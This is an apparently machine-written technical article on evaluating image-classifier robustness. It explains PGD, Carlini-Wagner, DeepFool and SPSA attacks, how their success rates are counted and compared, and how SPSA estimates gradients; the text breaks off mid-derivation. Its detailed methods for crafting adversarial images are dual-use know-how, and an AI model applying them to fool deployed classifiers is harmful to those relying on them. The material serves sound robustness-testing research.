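# SPSA and DeepFool as weak reference attacks: success rates against PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and their use as sanity checks

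## Adversarial attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The changed image is called an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Christian Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing such images. On Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner obtained any label they chose by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no viewer could detect.

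Researchers measure a classifier's robust accuracy by attacking it and calculating the share of test images that it still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because any adversarial example the attack finds is real, but a weak attack can miss others.

Much of this work relies on projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and papers often report SPSA and DeepFool alongside them. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) uses only the model's outputs at randomly perturbed inputs to estimate which way to change the image. DeepFool treats the classifier as if it were linear, steps towards the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes. Evaluators generally expect both to succeed less often than PGD or Carlini-Wagner on the same model. To use this comparison as a sanity check, they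 need to know whether a weak attack's lower success rate is evidence that the strong attack worked properly, and what has gone wrong when the weak attack does better.

### What the attacker may do and know

Robustness figures mean little without a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An untargeted attack, such as DeepFool, aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Carlini and Wagner wrote theirs as a targeted attack, but an evaluator can run it against every wrong class and keep the result for the easiest one.

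Capability usually means the size of the change. An image is stored as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 colour images, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. The perturbation, δ, is the list of changes to those numbers. Its l2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every number move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. A perturbation that changes every number in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 has an l2 norm of about 1.74, so the same value of ε sets different limits in the two norms.

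Neither norm captures what people find similar. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded threat model highly limited but keep it because it is precise. They add that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats.

A white-box attack has full access to the model, including its gradients. The gradient here is the list of derivatives of some loss with respect to each input number, and it gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. A gradient-free attack has access only to the model's outputs. White-box access is the more demanding test and the usual one, because an old security principle holds that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design.

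The choice of loss matters. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the largest. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Networks normally train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. The margin loss is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, so it is negative when the model misclassifies the image.

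Adversarial training is a defence in which an attack perturbs the training images and the network trains on the perturbed versions with their correct labels. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote it as a min-max problem, in which an inner step searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most and an outer step adjusts the network's weights to reduce that loss.

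### Two problems, and why nobody solves them exactly

Attacks on an image x with true label y address one of two problems. A fixed-budget attack tries to

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is a loss that grows as the model gets worse on the image. A minimum-norm attack tries to

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model misclassifying x + δ.

PGD is a fixed-budget attack, while Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool are minimum-norm attacks. In both kinds of attack, x + δ must remain a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

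A toy classifier sorts images with two pixels, a and b, into two classes, with a margin of 0.52 − a + 0.5b. The image (0.50, 0.20) has a margin of 0.12, so it is classified correctly. Under an l-infinity budget of 0.10, the strongest attack raises a to 0.60 and lowers b to 0.10, which brings the margin to −0.03. The minimum-norm attack moves each pixel by only 0.08, which brings the margin to zero, and any larger step in those directions flips the label. In l2, the shortest route to the boundary raises a by 0.096 and lowers b by 0.048, a distance of about 0.107. A budget of 0.10 is therefore enough in l-infinity but not in l2.

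The fixed-budget problem doesn't favor smaller perturbations, so a good solution tends to use the whole budget and leave the model confidently wrong. A good minimum-norm solution stops just across the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, so the model is barely wrong. In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) describe this as a trade-off between misclassification confidence and perturbation size. They also show how to compare the two kinds of attack. A minimum-norm attack's success rate at any budget ε is the share of images whose distance is no larger than ε. Getting distances from a fixed-budget attack takes more work, because it has to be rerun at different values of ε to find the smallest at which it succeeds.

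The toy example can be solved by hand because its margin is linear in the pixels. Real networks contain many nonlinear units, commonly ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing every ReLU as on or off makes the network linear, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ such patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. The fixed-budget problem is also hard. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that maximising the loss over a box of allowed inputs is NP-hard for some ReLU networks. For the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that even approximating the minimum distance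 to within a factor of about ln n is hard unless P = NP.

These are worst-case results, so the networks people actually train may be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and tools have improved much since. But Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe verification as an open problem. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and roughly 70,000 parameters, far fewer than is normal for such networks. The tools must decide whether changes of 1/255 can fool them, which is an eighth of the budget that Mądry and colleagues used on the same dataset. The competition also includes one network of 138 million parameters, with 18 queries, some of which perturb a single pixel.

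Evaluators rely on approximate search. Different searches fail on different images, which is why it makes sense to compare attacks.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD is repeated uphill walking with a fence. In the l-infinity form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, each iteration is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, α is the step size and Π is the projection, the operation that returns a point to the allowed region. (The word "descent" survives because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) One run goes as follows.

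1. Choose a random starting point inside the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, which costs one forward and one backward pass through the network.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every number by α in that direction. For an l2 budget, divide the gradient by its length instead and move a distance α along it.
4. Project. For l-infinity, clip each number to within ε of its original value; for l2, shrink the whole perturbation to length ε if it has grown longer. Keep all values between 0 and 1.
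5. Return to the gradient computation, for a set number of iterations.

A restart repeats the whole run from a new random point, and the attack succeeds on an image if any of its runs does.

On the toy classifier, with ε = 0.10 in l-infinity, α = 0.06 and minus the margin as the loss, pixel a may range from 0.40 to 0.60 and pixel b from 0.10 to 0.30. Suppose the random start is (0.46, 0.22), where the margin is 0.17, worse for the attacker than at the original image. The gradient of the loss is (1, −0.5), so each step increases a and decreases b. The first step leads to (0.52, 0.16), with a margin of 0.08. The second leads to (0.58, 0.10), where the margin is −0.01 and the label flips. A third would reach (0.64, 0.04), which is outside both pixels' ranges, so the projection returns it to (0.60, 0.10), the point with the lowest margin in the budget. Pixel b moves as fast as a in each step,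 although it affects the margin half as much. This is right under l-infinity, where moving b doesn't limit how far a can move, but inefficient under l2, where the two pixels share a budget.

PGD always finds the maximum loss on a linear toy model, but the loss of a real network has many local maxima, and a run may end on a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many points far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima than PGD does. They accepted that there might be isolated, much higher maxima that such methods do not find.

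A single run of PGD is still not enough, even though separate runs reach similar losses. At ε = 0.3, their adversarially trained MNIST network had a robust accuracy of 93.2% against 40 steps from a single start, but 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, their network classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. Because PGD attacks can differ considerably in strength, a comparison with a weaker attack needs to state the step count, step size and number of restarts.

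The strength of PGD also depends on its loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy. When a model is almost certain of the true class, the cross-entropy gradient is nearly zero, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. They found one CIFAR-10 defence on which nearly every gradient entry had vanished in this way, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the model's predictions, made the attack much more effective. The loss also mattered across the 43 l-infinity models they compared, where a well-tuned PGD with momentum left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the logit margin.

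### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner designed attacks for three norms, and the l2 version is the one described here. It starts from the minimum-norm problem: find the smallest δ for which the model assigns x + δ to a target class t. The label jumps from one class to another without passing through anything in between, so as a constraint it offers gradient descent nothing to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore moved it into the objective as a penalty:

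minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), with x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1),

f(x′) = max( largest logit other than t's − logit of t, −κ ).

The squared distance keeps the image close to the original. The term f pushes the target's logit above all the others, and the constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. For an untargeted attack, the margin loss replaces the difference inside f.

Carlini and Wagner chose an f based on logits after testing seven versions, whose average distortion differed threefold between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, which earlier work had favoured, did worst because its gradient varies so much, averaging 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the adversarial example, where f outweighs the distance term. Logits change almost linearly between the two points, so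 one value of c can work throughout.

The tanh keeps pixel values valid. The search varies w, which can be any real number, but tanh(w) always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1. Simple clipping can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, and building the clipping into the objective creates flat regions where no gradient moves an out-of-range pixel back.

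The toy classifier also helps with the choice of c. With κ = 0 and c = 0.1, the minimum of the objective is at (0.55, 0.175), where the margin is still 0.0575, so the attack fails because the distance term outweighs the misclassification term. At c = 0.192 the minimum reaches the decision boundary, 0.107 from the original, which is the correct answer. A larger c does no harm in the toy classifier, but on a real network it makes the early steps greedy, and the search settles on a more distant adversarial example. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but with larger distortions. They therefore use a binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success, and keep the closest adversarial example.

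This takes a lot of computation. Their experiments used 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. That is 200,000 steps for one image, compared with 20 steps of PGD in the CIFAR-10 figures above. Much of that computation usually adds little, since Adam usually came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 steps. Many published runs use fewer steps, and Cinà and colleagues limited the whole search to 2,000 forward and backward passes to compare it fairly with other attacks.

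The parameter κ controls confidence. At κ = 0, the penalty stops falling once the target class's score matches the highest score among the other classes. A larger κ keeps the penalty falling until the target leads by κ, which requires a larger perturbation. In the toy example, κ = 0.05 lengthens it from 0.107 to 0.152. Adversarial examples made with a larger κ also transfer better, meaning that those made on one model are more likely to fool another. Between two MNIST networks that Carlini and Wagner trained on separate halves of the data, the transfer rate rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. For measuring minimum distances, κ should be 0, and a Carlini-Wagner result with a large κ is not a fair comparison for DeepFool.

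Many table entries labeled "CW" refer to PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, run at a fixed budget, rather than the minimum-norm attack with its search over c. The "CW" row for CIFAR-10 from Mądry and colleagues is one example. Accuracy in that row is 46.8% after 30 steps, compared with 45.8% under PGD with cross-entropy, so the "CW" variant was slightly weaker. This result doesn't show how the minimum-norm attack would have performed.

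### How the two became yardsticks

The Carlini-Wagner attack became a standard test by breaking defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner succeeded on 100% of images. They also worked out why the older attacks had failed. Distillation made the logits up to about a hundred times larger, so the probabilities saturated and the gradients rounded to zero. Adversarial examples were still as close to the original images as before, or nearly as close, but the older attacks could no longer find them. After that, it was hard to take a new defence seriously if its designers had tested it only against attacks that distillation could also withstand.

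PGD was appealing because it is a short algorithm, needs one forward and one backward pass per step, and came with a defence, adversarial training against PGD itself, that held up when others tried to break it. In 2020, Croce and Hein called it the most popular way to test robustness.

In 2019, Nicholas Carlini, Aleksander Mądry and colleagues recommended starting with PGD for l-infinity distortion and with Carlini-Wagner for l2. They also warned that both attacks were designed for standard networks, that no attack is strongest on every model, and that default settings may fail on a new defence. Evaluators often overlook this warning. Evaluations now usually start from a stronger automated ensemble, most often AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as a popular benchmark. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are improved versions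 of PGD.

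## What "weak" means and how success rates are counted

### True risk, measured risk and obscurity

A robust accuracy figure depends on the attack as well as on the model. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, separated the two with three definitions. The true adversarial risk of a model m is

L = E[ max ℓ(m(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x ],

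where ℓ is a loss and E is the average over images x and their true labels y. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one, L is the share of images that have at least one misclassified image within the budget. This includes images that the model gets wrong with no perturbation at all. The true robust accuracy is 1 − L.

Nobody can compute that maximum for a large network. An evaluator instead runs some attack f, which returns one image f(x) within the budget, and measures the surrogate risk:

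L̂(f) = E[ ℓ(m(f(x)), y) ].

The difference, L − L̂(f), is the model's obscurity to f. With the 0-or-1 loss, it is the share of images for which an adversarial example exists but f does not find one.

The surrogate risk can't exceed the true risk, because on any image f returns one point within the budget, and the loss at that point is at most the highest loss within the budget. Averaging over images preserves this inequality. Every attack therefore gives a lower bound on risk and an upper bound on robust accuracy, provided that its images are within the budget and the evaluator classifies them with the complete defended model. An ordinary test error can be too high or too low, and it becomes more accurate as the test set grows. A robust accuracy figure also contains an error that always overstates robustness, which can be reduced only by a better attack and not by more test images.

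Obscurity depends on L, so nobody can compute it exactly in general, but running a second attack g gives a lower bound of L̂(g) − L̂(f) on the obscurity to f. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that passes each image through a denoising network before an ImageNet classifier. The defended model kept 75% accuracy on adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier, but its accuracy fell to 0% when they ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the obscurity to the original attack is exactly 75 percentage points on the images tested.

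A model with no obscurity could also have scored 75%. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about AutoAttack in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They argue that a high robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

### What makes an attack weak

SPSA is weak because it has less information than PGD, which uses the gradient itself. An attacker with white-box access should never do worse than SPSA, because they could run SPSA too. A transfer attack, which makes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another, may have even less information.

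DeepFool uses the model's gradients, but its search is cruder, and its linear approximations may make it miss a closer point on the decision boundary. Its adversarial examples are also fragile because they only just fool the model. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-examined a defence that applies JPEG compression to its inputs. The defended network had 74% robust accuracy against DeepFool examples made on the undefended network, but 1% against a PGD attack that aimed for confident errors. The PGD attack also took the compression into account, which must explain part of the drop.

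A thorough search can also fail because it maximises the wrong quantity. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that an input that maximises an upper bound on the classification error need not be misclassified. Cross-entropy has this defect when there are more than two classes. Suppose one image within the budget gets a probability of 0.34 for the true class and 0.33 for each of two others, while a second image gets 0.45 for the true class and 0.55 for one other. The first has the higher cross-entropy, 1.08 against 0.80, but only the second is misclassified. The margin loss is higher for the second image.

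Any attack is weak if it is run with too little computation. One defence, an ensemble of several networks, had a robust accuracy of 48% when it was first tested with 10 steps of PGD. Pintor and colleagues ran 100 steps and reduced it to 0%. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of iterations and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, but say it is not unusual for an attack without gradients to need more than 100,000 queries. An SPSA run with only as many queries as PGD would therefore be weak both because it only estimates the gradient and because it has too few queries.

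A faulty implementation can also weaken an attack. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used Python libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point of the search, even if that point was correctly classified and an earlier one was not. On a defence with a very noisy loss, this lost a valid adversarial example for 23% of the images.

Evaluators expect SPSA and DeepFool to succeed less often than PGD or Carlini-Wagner because their designs rely on limited information and a crude search. Short runs and bugs can weaken PGD or Carlini-Wagner just as easily, and evaluators run a weak attack beside a strong one to try to catch those faults.

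The "weak attacks" in the title of *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) are the gradient and transfer attacks that designers had used to test their own defences, not SPSA. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA where gradients were missing or had vanished. Elsewhere, PGD was enough once they applied it to the whole defended model. Not everyone considers Carlini-Wagner strong. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) groups it with DeepFool as an attack that overestimates robustness. Whether an attack is weak depends on the model, the budget and how it is run.

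### Which images count

Let d(x) be the size of the perturbation that an attack finds for image x. It is 0 if the model already misclassifies x, and infinite if the attack finds nothing. Cinà and colleagues define the success rate at budget ε as the share of all test images with d(x) ≤ ε, which includes images the model misclassifies without any perturbation. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this success rate. At ε = 0, it equals the clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unmodified images.

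Many papers leave out the images that the model misclassified to begin with, on the grounds that the attack did nothing there. If A is the clean accuracy and R the robust accuracy, the two success rates are

1 − R over all images, and (A − R) / A over the images first classified correctly.

Croce and Hein measured a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. The attack's success rate is 56.0% if images the network already misclassified count as successes, and 49.5% if those images are excluded. Counting only the newly misclassified images but dividing by the whole test set gives 43.1%.

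The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking of models. Another CIFAR-10 defence in the same tests had a clean accuracy of 80.89% and a robust accuracy of 43.48%. AutoAttack succeeded slightly more often against it than against the Mądry network when counted over all images, at 56.5%. It succeeded less often when counted over only the images first classified correctly, at 46.2%, because this model misclassified more images before the attack.

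Two attacks on the same model always keep their order if the evaluator counts both in the same way, though leaving out misclassified images widens the gap between them. Mixing the two ways of counting can distort the comparison, and this is easy to do when the figures come from different papers. On the Mądry network, a version of PGD with automatic step sizes left 44.75% robust accuracy, and Square Attack, a gradient-free random search, left 53.10%, a gap of 8.35 points. If PGD's success rate is taken over correctly classified images (48.6%) and Square Attack's over all images (46.9%), the gap shrinks to less than two points.

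Papers also differ in which label changes they count and which images they test. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count any change of label as a success, even when the attack moves a misclassified image into its correct class. When Uesato and colleagues retested a randomised defence, their figures differed from the original ones because they picked 1,000 images at random, whereas the defence's designers had used only images that every member of a fixed ensemble classified correctly.

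### Budgets and distances

The budget matters at least as much as the choice of images. Suppose a model classifies five images correctly. DeepFool finds adversarial examples at distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4, and Carlini-Wagner finds them at 0.15, 0.3, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.9, with the images in the same order. Carlini-Wagner finds a closer adversarial example for every image, but at some budgets the two attacks have the same success rate.

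| Budget | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.65 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 100% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

With no limit on perturbation size, any working attack should reach 100% success, if only by turning the image into a picture of something else. In the l-infinity norm, a distance of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same solid grey. Success rate without a limit therefore doesn't measure an attack's strength. In AttackBench, one version of DeepFool succeeded on 98.6% of images without a limit, but its perturbations were far larger than necessary.

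A success rate below 100% with no perturbation limit shows that the attack isn't working as it should. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of PGD without a perturbation limit against six published defences, using ten images for each. Every run failed on at least two of the ten images, and on one defence both versions failed on all ten. They concluded that the published evaluations of those defences were unreliable.

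For attacks without a budget, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance, or stating a distance threshold above which an adversarial example counts as a failure. In the example, DeepFool has a mean distance of 0.7 and a median of 0.6, while Carlini-Wagner has a mean of 0.5 and a median of 0.45. The median is the budget at which an attack succeeds on half the images.

Leaving failures out of the mean can make an attack look stronger. If DeepFool had found no adversarial example for the fifth image and the evaluator averaged over the other four, its mean distance would fall from 0.7 to 0.525. The median is a better measure here because the evaluator can count the missing distance as infinite, which leaves the median at 0.6.

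*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) observes that a robust accuracy of 90% at some budget gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. In the example, a robust accuracy of 40% under Carlini-Wagner at a budget of 0.5 doesn't show that one image can be successfully attacked at 0.15.

A curve of robust accuracy against budget shows much more than a result at a single ε, and it guards against picking a convenient ε. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences in l2 and found that 17 of them moved at least five places when the budget exceeded the usual reference value.

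### The worst case for each image

An evaluator who has run several attacks can combine them into a per-example worst case by keeping the smallest distance any of them found for each image. At any given budget, an image then counts as broken if at least one attack broke it, so the combined success rate is at least as high as that of the best single attack.

How much adding an attack helps depends on whether it succeeds on images that the others miss. DeepFool adds nothing in the example, since Carlini-Wagner finds a smaller distance on all five images. A third attack with distances of 0.8 on each of the first four images and 0.3 on the fifth would succeed on only 20% at a budget of 0.5, less than DeepFool. But combined with Carlini-Wagner, it would raise the success rate from 60% to 80%, because it breaks the fifth image, which Carlini-Wagner can't break within that budget.

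Average success rates don't show how much two attacks overlap. If each succeeds on 60% of images, at least one of them may succeed on anywhere from 60% to 100%, and the exact figure has to be computed from the results for each image. In practice, combining attacks often gains little. On the Mądry network, the best of AutoAttack's four attacks left 44.28% robust accuracy, and all four together left 44.04%. On a defence that is harder for gradient attacks, the best single attack left 20.44% and the combination left 18.50%, even though the second-best attack alone left 32.34%.

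The combination takes as much computation as all its component attacks together, so it is unfair to compare it with a single attack given a fraction of that computation. Randomised models need extra care because an attack that tries often enough may succeed by luck. For these models, Croce and Hein chose the attack with the best average over five runs on each image.

### The optimality score

AttackBench grades each attack against the per-example worst case, which is the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for that example. This stands in for the true minimum distance, which is unknown. Scoring an attack on one model takes four steps.

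1. Plot the attack's robust accuracy against the budget, and do the same for the combination of all attacks.
2. Find ε₀, the smallest budget at which the combination brings robust accuracy to zero.
3. Calculate the area under each curve from 0 to ε₀. A stronger attack has a smaller area, because accuracy falls sooner.
4. Calculate

score = (A·ε₀ − area of the attack) / (A·ε₀ − area of the combination),

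where A is the clean accuracy.

An attack that never succeeds has an area of A·ε₀ and scores 0. One that matches the combination on every image scores 1, or 100 on AttackBench's scale. The scaling is necessary because a model with lower clean accuracy starts with a lower curve, so raw areas aren't comparable between models, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) explains.

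For the five images, with only DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner in the pool, A is 1 and ε₀ is 0.9. When every image is initially classified correctly, the area is the mean distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. That gives 0.5 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.6 for DeepFool, whose distance of 1.4 counts as 0.9. DeepFool's score is (0.9 − 0.6) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75, or 75 out of 100. The cut-off limits how much a bad failure can lower the score. DeepFool would still score 75 if it had needed a distance of 5 for the last image or found no adversarial example.

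The score also depends on which attacks are in the pool. Adding the third attack lowers the best distance for the fifth image from 0.9 to 0.3, and ε₀ drops to 0.7. Carlini-Wagner's score falls from 100 to 75 and DeepFool's from 75 to 56, although neither attack has changed. A score of 100 means only that no other attack in the pool did better on any image, so a closer adversarial example may still exist.

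AttackBench averages the scores over five CIFAR-10 models or four ImageNet models, which can hide wide differences between models. One implementation of an attack that tries to change as few pixel values as possible averaged 39.3 on CIFAR-10, but its scores on the individual models ranged from 14.5 to 58.5. Even AutoAttack's l2 scores varied from 93.7 to almost 100 when Scionis and colleagues estimated its curve on 30 models.

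Fixed-budget attacks are at a disadvantage in the benchmark because they must split the 2,000 forward and backward passes across ten runs at different budgets. Plain PGD gets only about 100 steps per run, so its score reflects a fairly short attack. Someone who needs only one budget could run PGD for much longer.

Scores can differ widely between implementations of the same algorithm. The improved PGD used in AutoAttack scored 90.9 on CIFAR-10 in the l1 norm with its original code, but about 26 in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues traced this to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original code did badly, scoring 36.2 in l2 against 95.9 for another library's version, which had a different default loss.

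AttackBench also records the best adversarial example that appears at any point in the search, even if faulty code makes the attack return a worse one. An evaluator who runs the same library directly and uses whatever it returns may therefore get a weaker attack than the score suggests.

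## How the SPSA attack works

SPSA works much like PGD, but it estimates the gradient instead of computing it exactly. The estimate comes from a general optimisation method that predates adversarial examples by two decades. Most of the attack's strengths and weaknesses follow from how that estimate works.

### Estimating a gradient from two measurements

Spall (1992), in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation*, considered how to minimise a function of many variables when only noisy measurements of its value are available. The standard method at the time changed one variable at a time. For a function f and a small step δ, it estimates entry j of the gradient as

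[ f(x + δeⱼ) − f(x − δeⱼ) ] / 2δ,

where eⱼ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position j. This takes two evaluations for every entry. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so one gradient costs 6,144 evaluations. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 numbers and needs 301,056.

Spall's method changes all the variables at once. It draws a random vector v, evaluates f on both sides of x along v, and estimates entry j as

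[ f(x + δv) − f(x − δv) ] / (2δvⱼ).

The numerator is the same for every entry, so the whole gradient takes two evaluations however many variables there are. This looks too cheap to work, because the method credits the entire change in f to each variable in turn. Suppose f is linear near x, with gradient g. With three variables, the estimate of the first entry is then

g₁ + (g₂v₂ + g₃v₃) / v₁.

The second term is an error, but its sign is random. If the entries of v are independent and symmetric about zero, the error averages to zero over many draws.

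SPSA divides by each entry of the random vector v, so an entry close to zero would produce a huge estimate. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, therefore rules out normal and uniform distributions and recommends making each entry +1 or −1 with equal probability, which also makes dividing by an entry the same as multiplying by it.

Spall's main theoretical result is that, with suitable step sizes, SPSA needs about as many iterations as one-at-a-time differences to reach a given accuracy, and therefore far fewer evaluations in total. In one example, a neural network with 412 weights controls a wastewater treatment plant. After 80 iterations the two methods had reached similar accuracy, but SPSA had used 160 evaluations and one-at-a-time differences had used 65,920.

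That result applies to the long run, with a smooth function and step sizes that shrink at particular rates. An attack on a neural network runs for perhaps 100 iterations with a fixed δ, on a function with many kinks, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the result there. Spall also advises using the real gradient where it is conveniently and reliably available. In theory, the error after k iterations shrinks as k^(−1/2) for gradient-based methods and as k^(−1/3) for most methods that estimate the gradient. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many iterations with the real gradient and 1,000 times as many with an estimated one.

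### From optimiser to attack

Uesato and colleagues turned the method into an l-infinity attack in 2018. The function f is the margin loss, and the goal is to push it below zero. For one image, the attack runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image, and keep all pixel values valid.
2. Draw n random vectors v₁, …, vₙ, each with one entry of +1 or −1 for every number in the image.
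3. For each vector, run the model on xₜ + δvᵢ and xₜ − δvᵢ, where xₜ is the current image, and compute

 gᵢ = [ f(xₜ + δvᵢ) − f(xₜ − δvᵢ) ] vᵢ / 2δ.

4. Average the n estimates.
5. Take a step against the average with the Adam optimiser, so that the margin falls.
6. Project the result back into the budget, as in PGD.
7. Stop if the margin is low enough or the iterations have run out. Otherwise draw new vectors and repeat.

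The formula in step 3 corrects a misprint. The published algorithm has x instead of xₜ in the second term, and x is undefined at that point. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019), which restates the attack, defines xₜ as the perturbed image at the current iteration, and the difference only makes sense if both terms use it. Reading x as the original image would make the attack much worse. For example, if the margin had fallen by 1 since the start, that drop would appear in every difference regardless of the vector. With δ = 0.01, dividing by 0.02 would turn it into an error of magnitude 50 in every entry of gᵢ. The errors would have random signs, but averaging them away would take a very large number of vectors.

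The printed algorithm shows a plain gradient step, but the settings that Uesato and colleagues list are for Adam, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running measure of that entry's size. On the first step, this leaves only the sign, so every number in the image moves by the learning rate, as in PGD with a sign step. Later steps also include momentum from earlier gradient estimates.

The overall scale of the gradient estimate hardly matters because the attack uses Adam. A GitHub bug report, *TensorFlow Implementation of SPSA seems to calculate gradient incorrectly*, pointed out that the code in CleverHans, the library where Uesato and colleagues released their attack, made the gradient 100 times too small. The developers first planned to adjust the learning rate, then realised that Adam already corrects for the scale. With the plain gradient step in the published algorithm, the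 same bug would have made every step 100 times too short.

### An example with three numbers

For example, suppose an "image" has three numbers and the margin near it is linear with gradient (3, −1, 2). If the vector is (1, −1, 1) and δ = 0.01, moving the image by δ times the vector raises the margin by 0.06, and moving it the other way lowers the margin by 0.06. The difference between the two margins is 0.12, and dividing it by 2δ = 0.02 gives 6. Multiplying the vector by 6 gives a gradient estimate of (6, −6, 6).

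There are eight possible sign vectors, but a vector and its opposite always give the same estimate, so only four cases remain.

| Vector, or its opposite | Difference divided by 2δ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 4 | (4, 4, 4) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 6 | (6, −6, 6) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 2 | (2, −2, −2) |

The average of the four estimates is (3, −1, 2), the exact gradient, though none of them is close to it. The vector (1, 1, −1) gives no information about which way to go, because its changes to the margin cancel out. The estimates from (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1) each have one entry with the wrong sign. Only the estimate from (1, −1, 1) has the correct sign in every entry, but the sizes of all three are wrong.

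### How noisy the estimate is

The same calculation works for any number of dimensions D. If the loss is linear near the current image, with gradient g, one vector v gives the estimate (g·v)v, where g·v is the sum of the products of matching entries of g and v.

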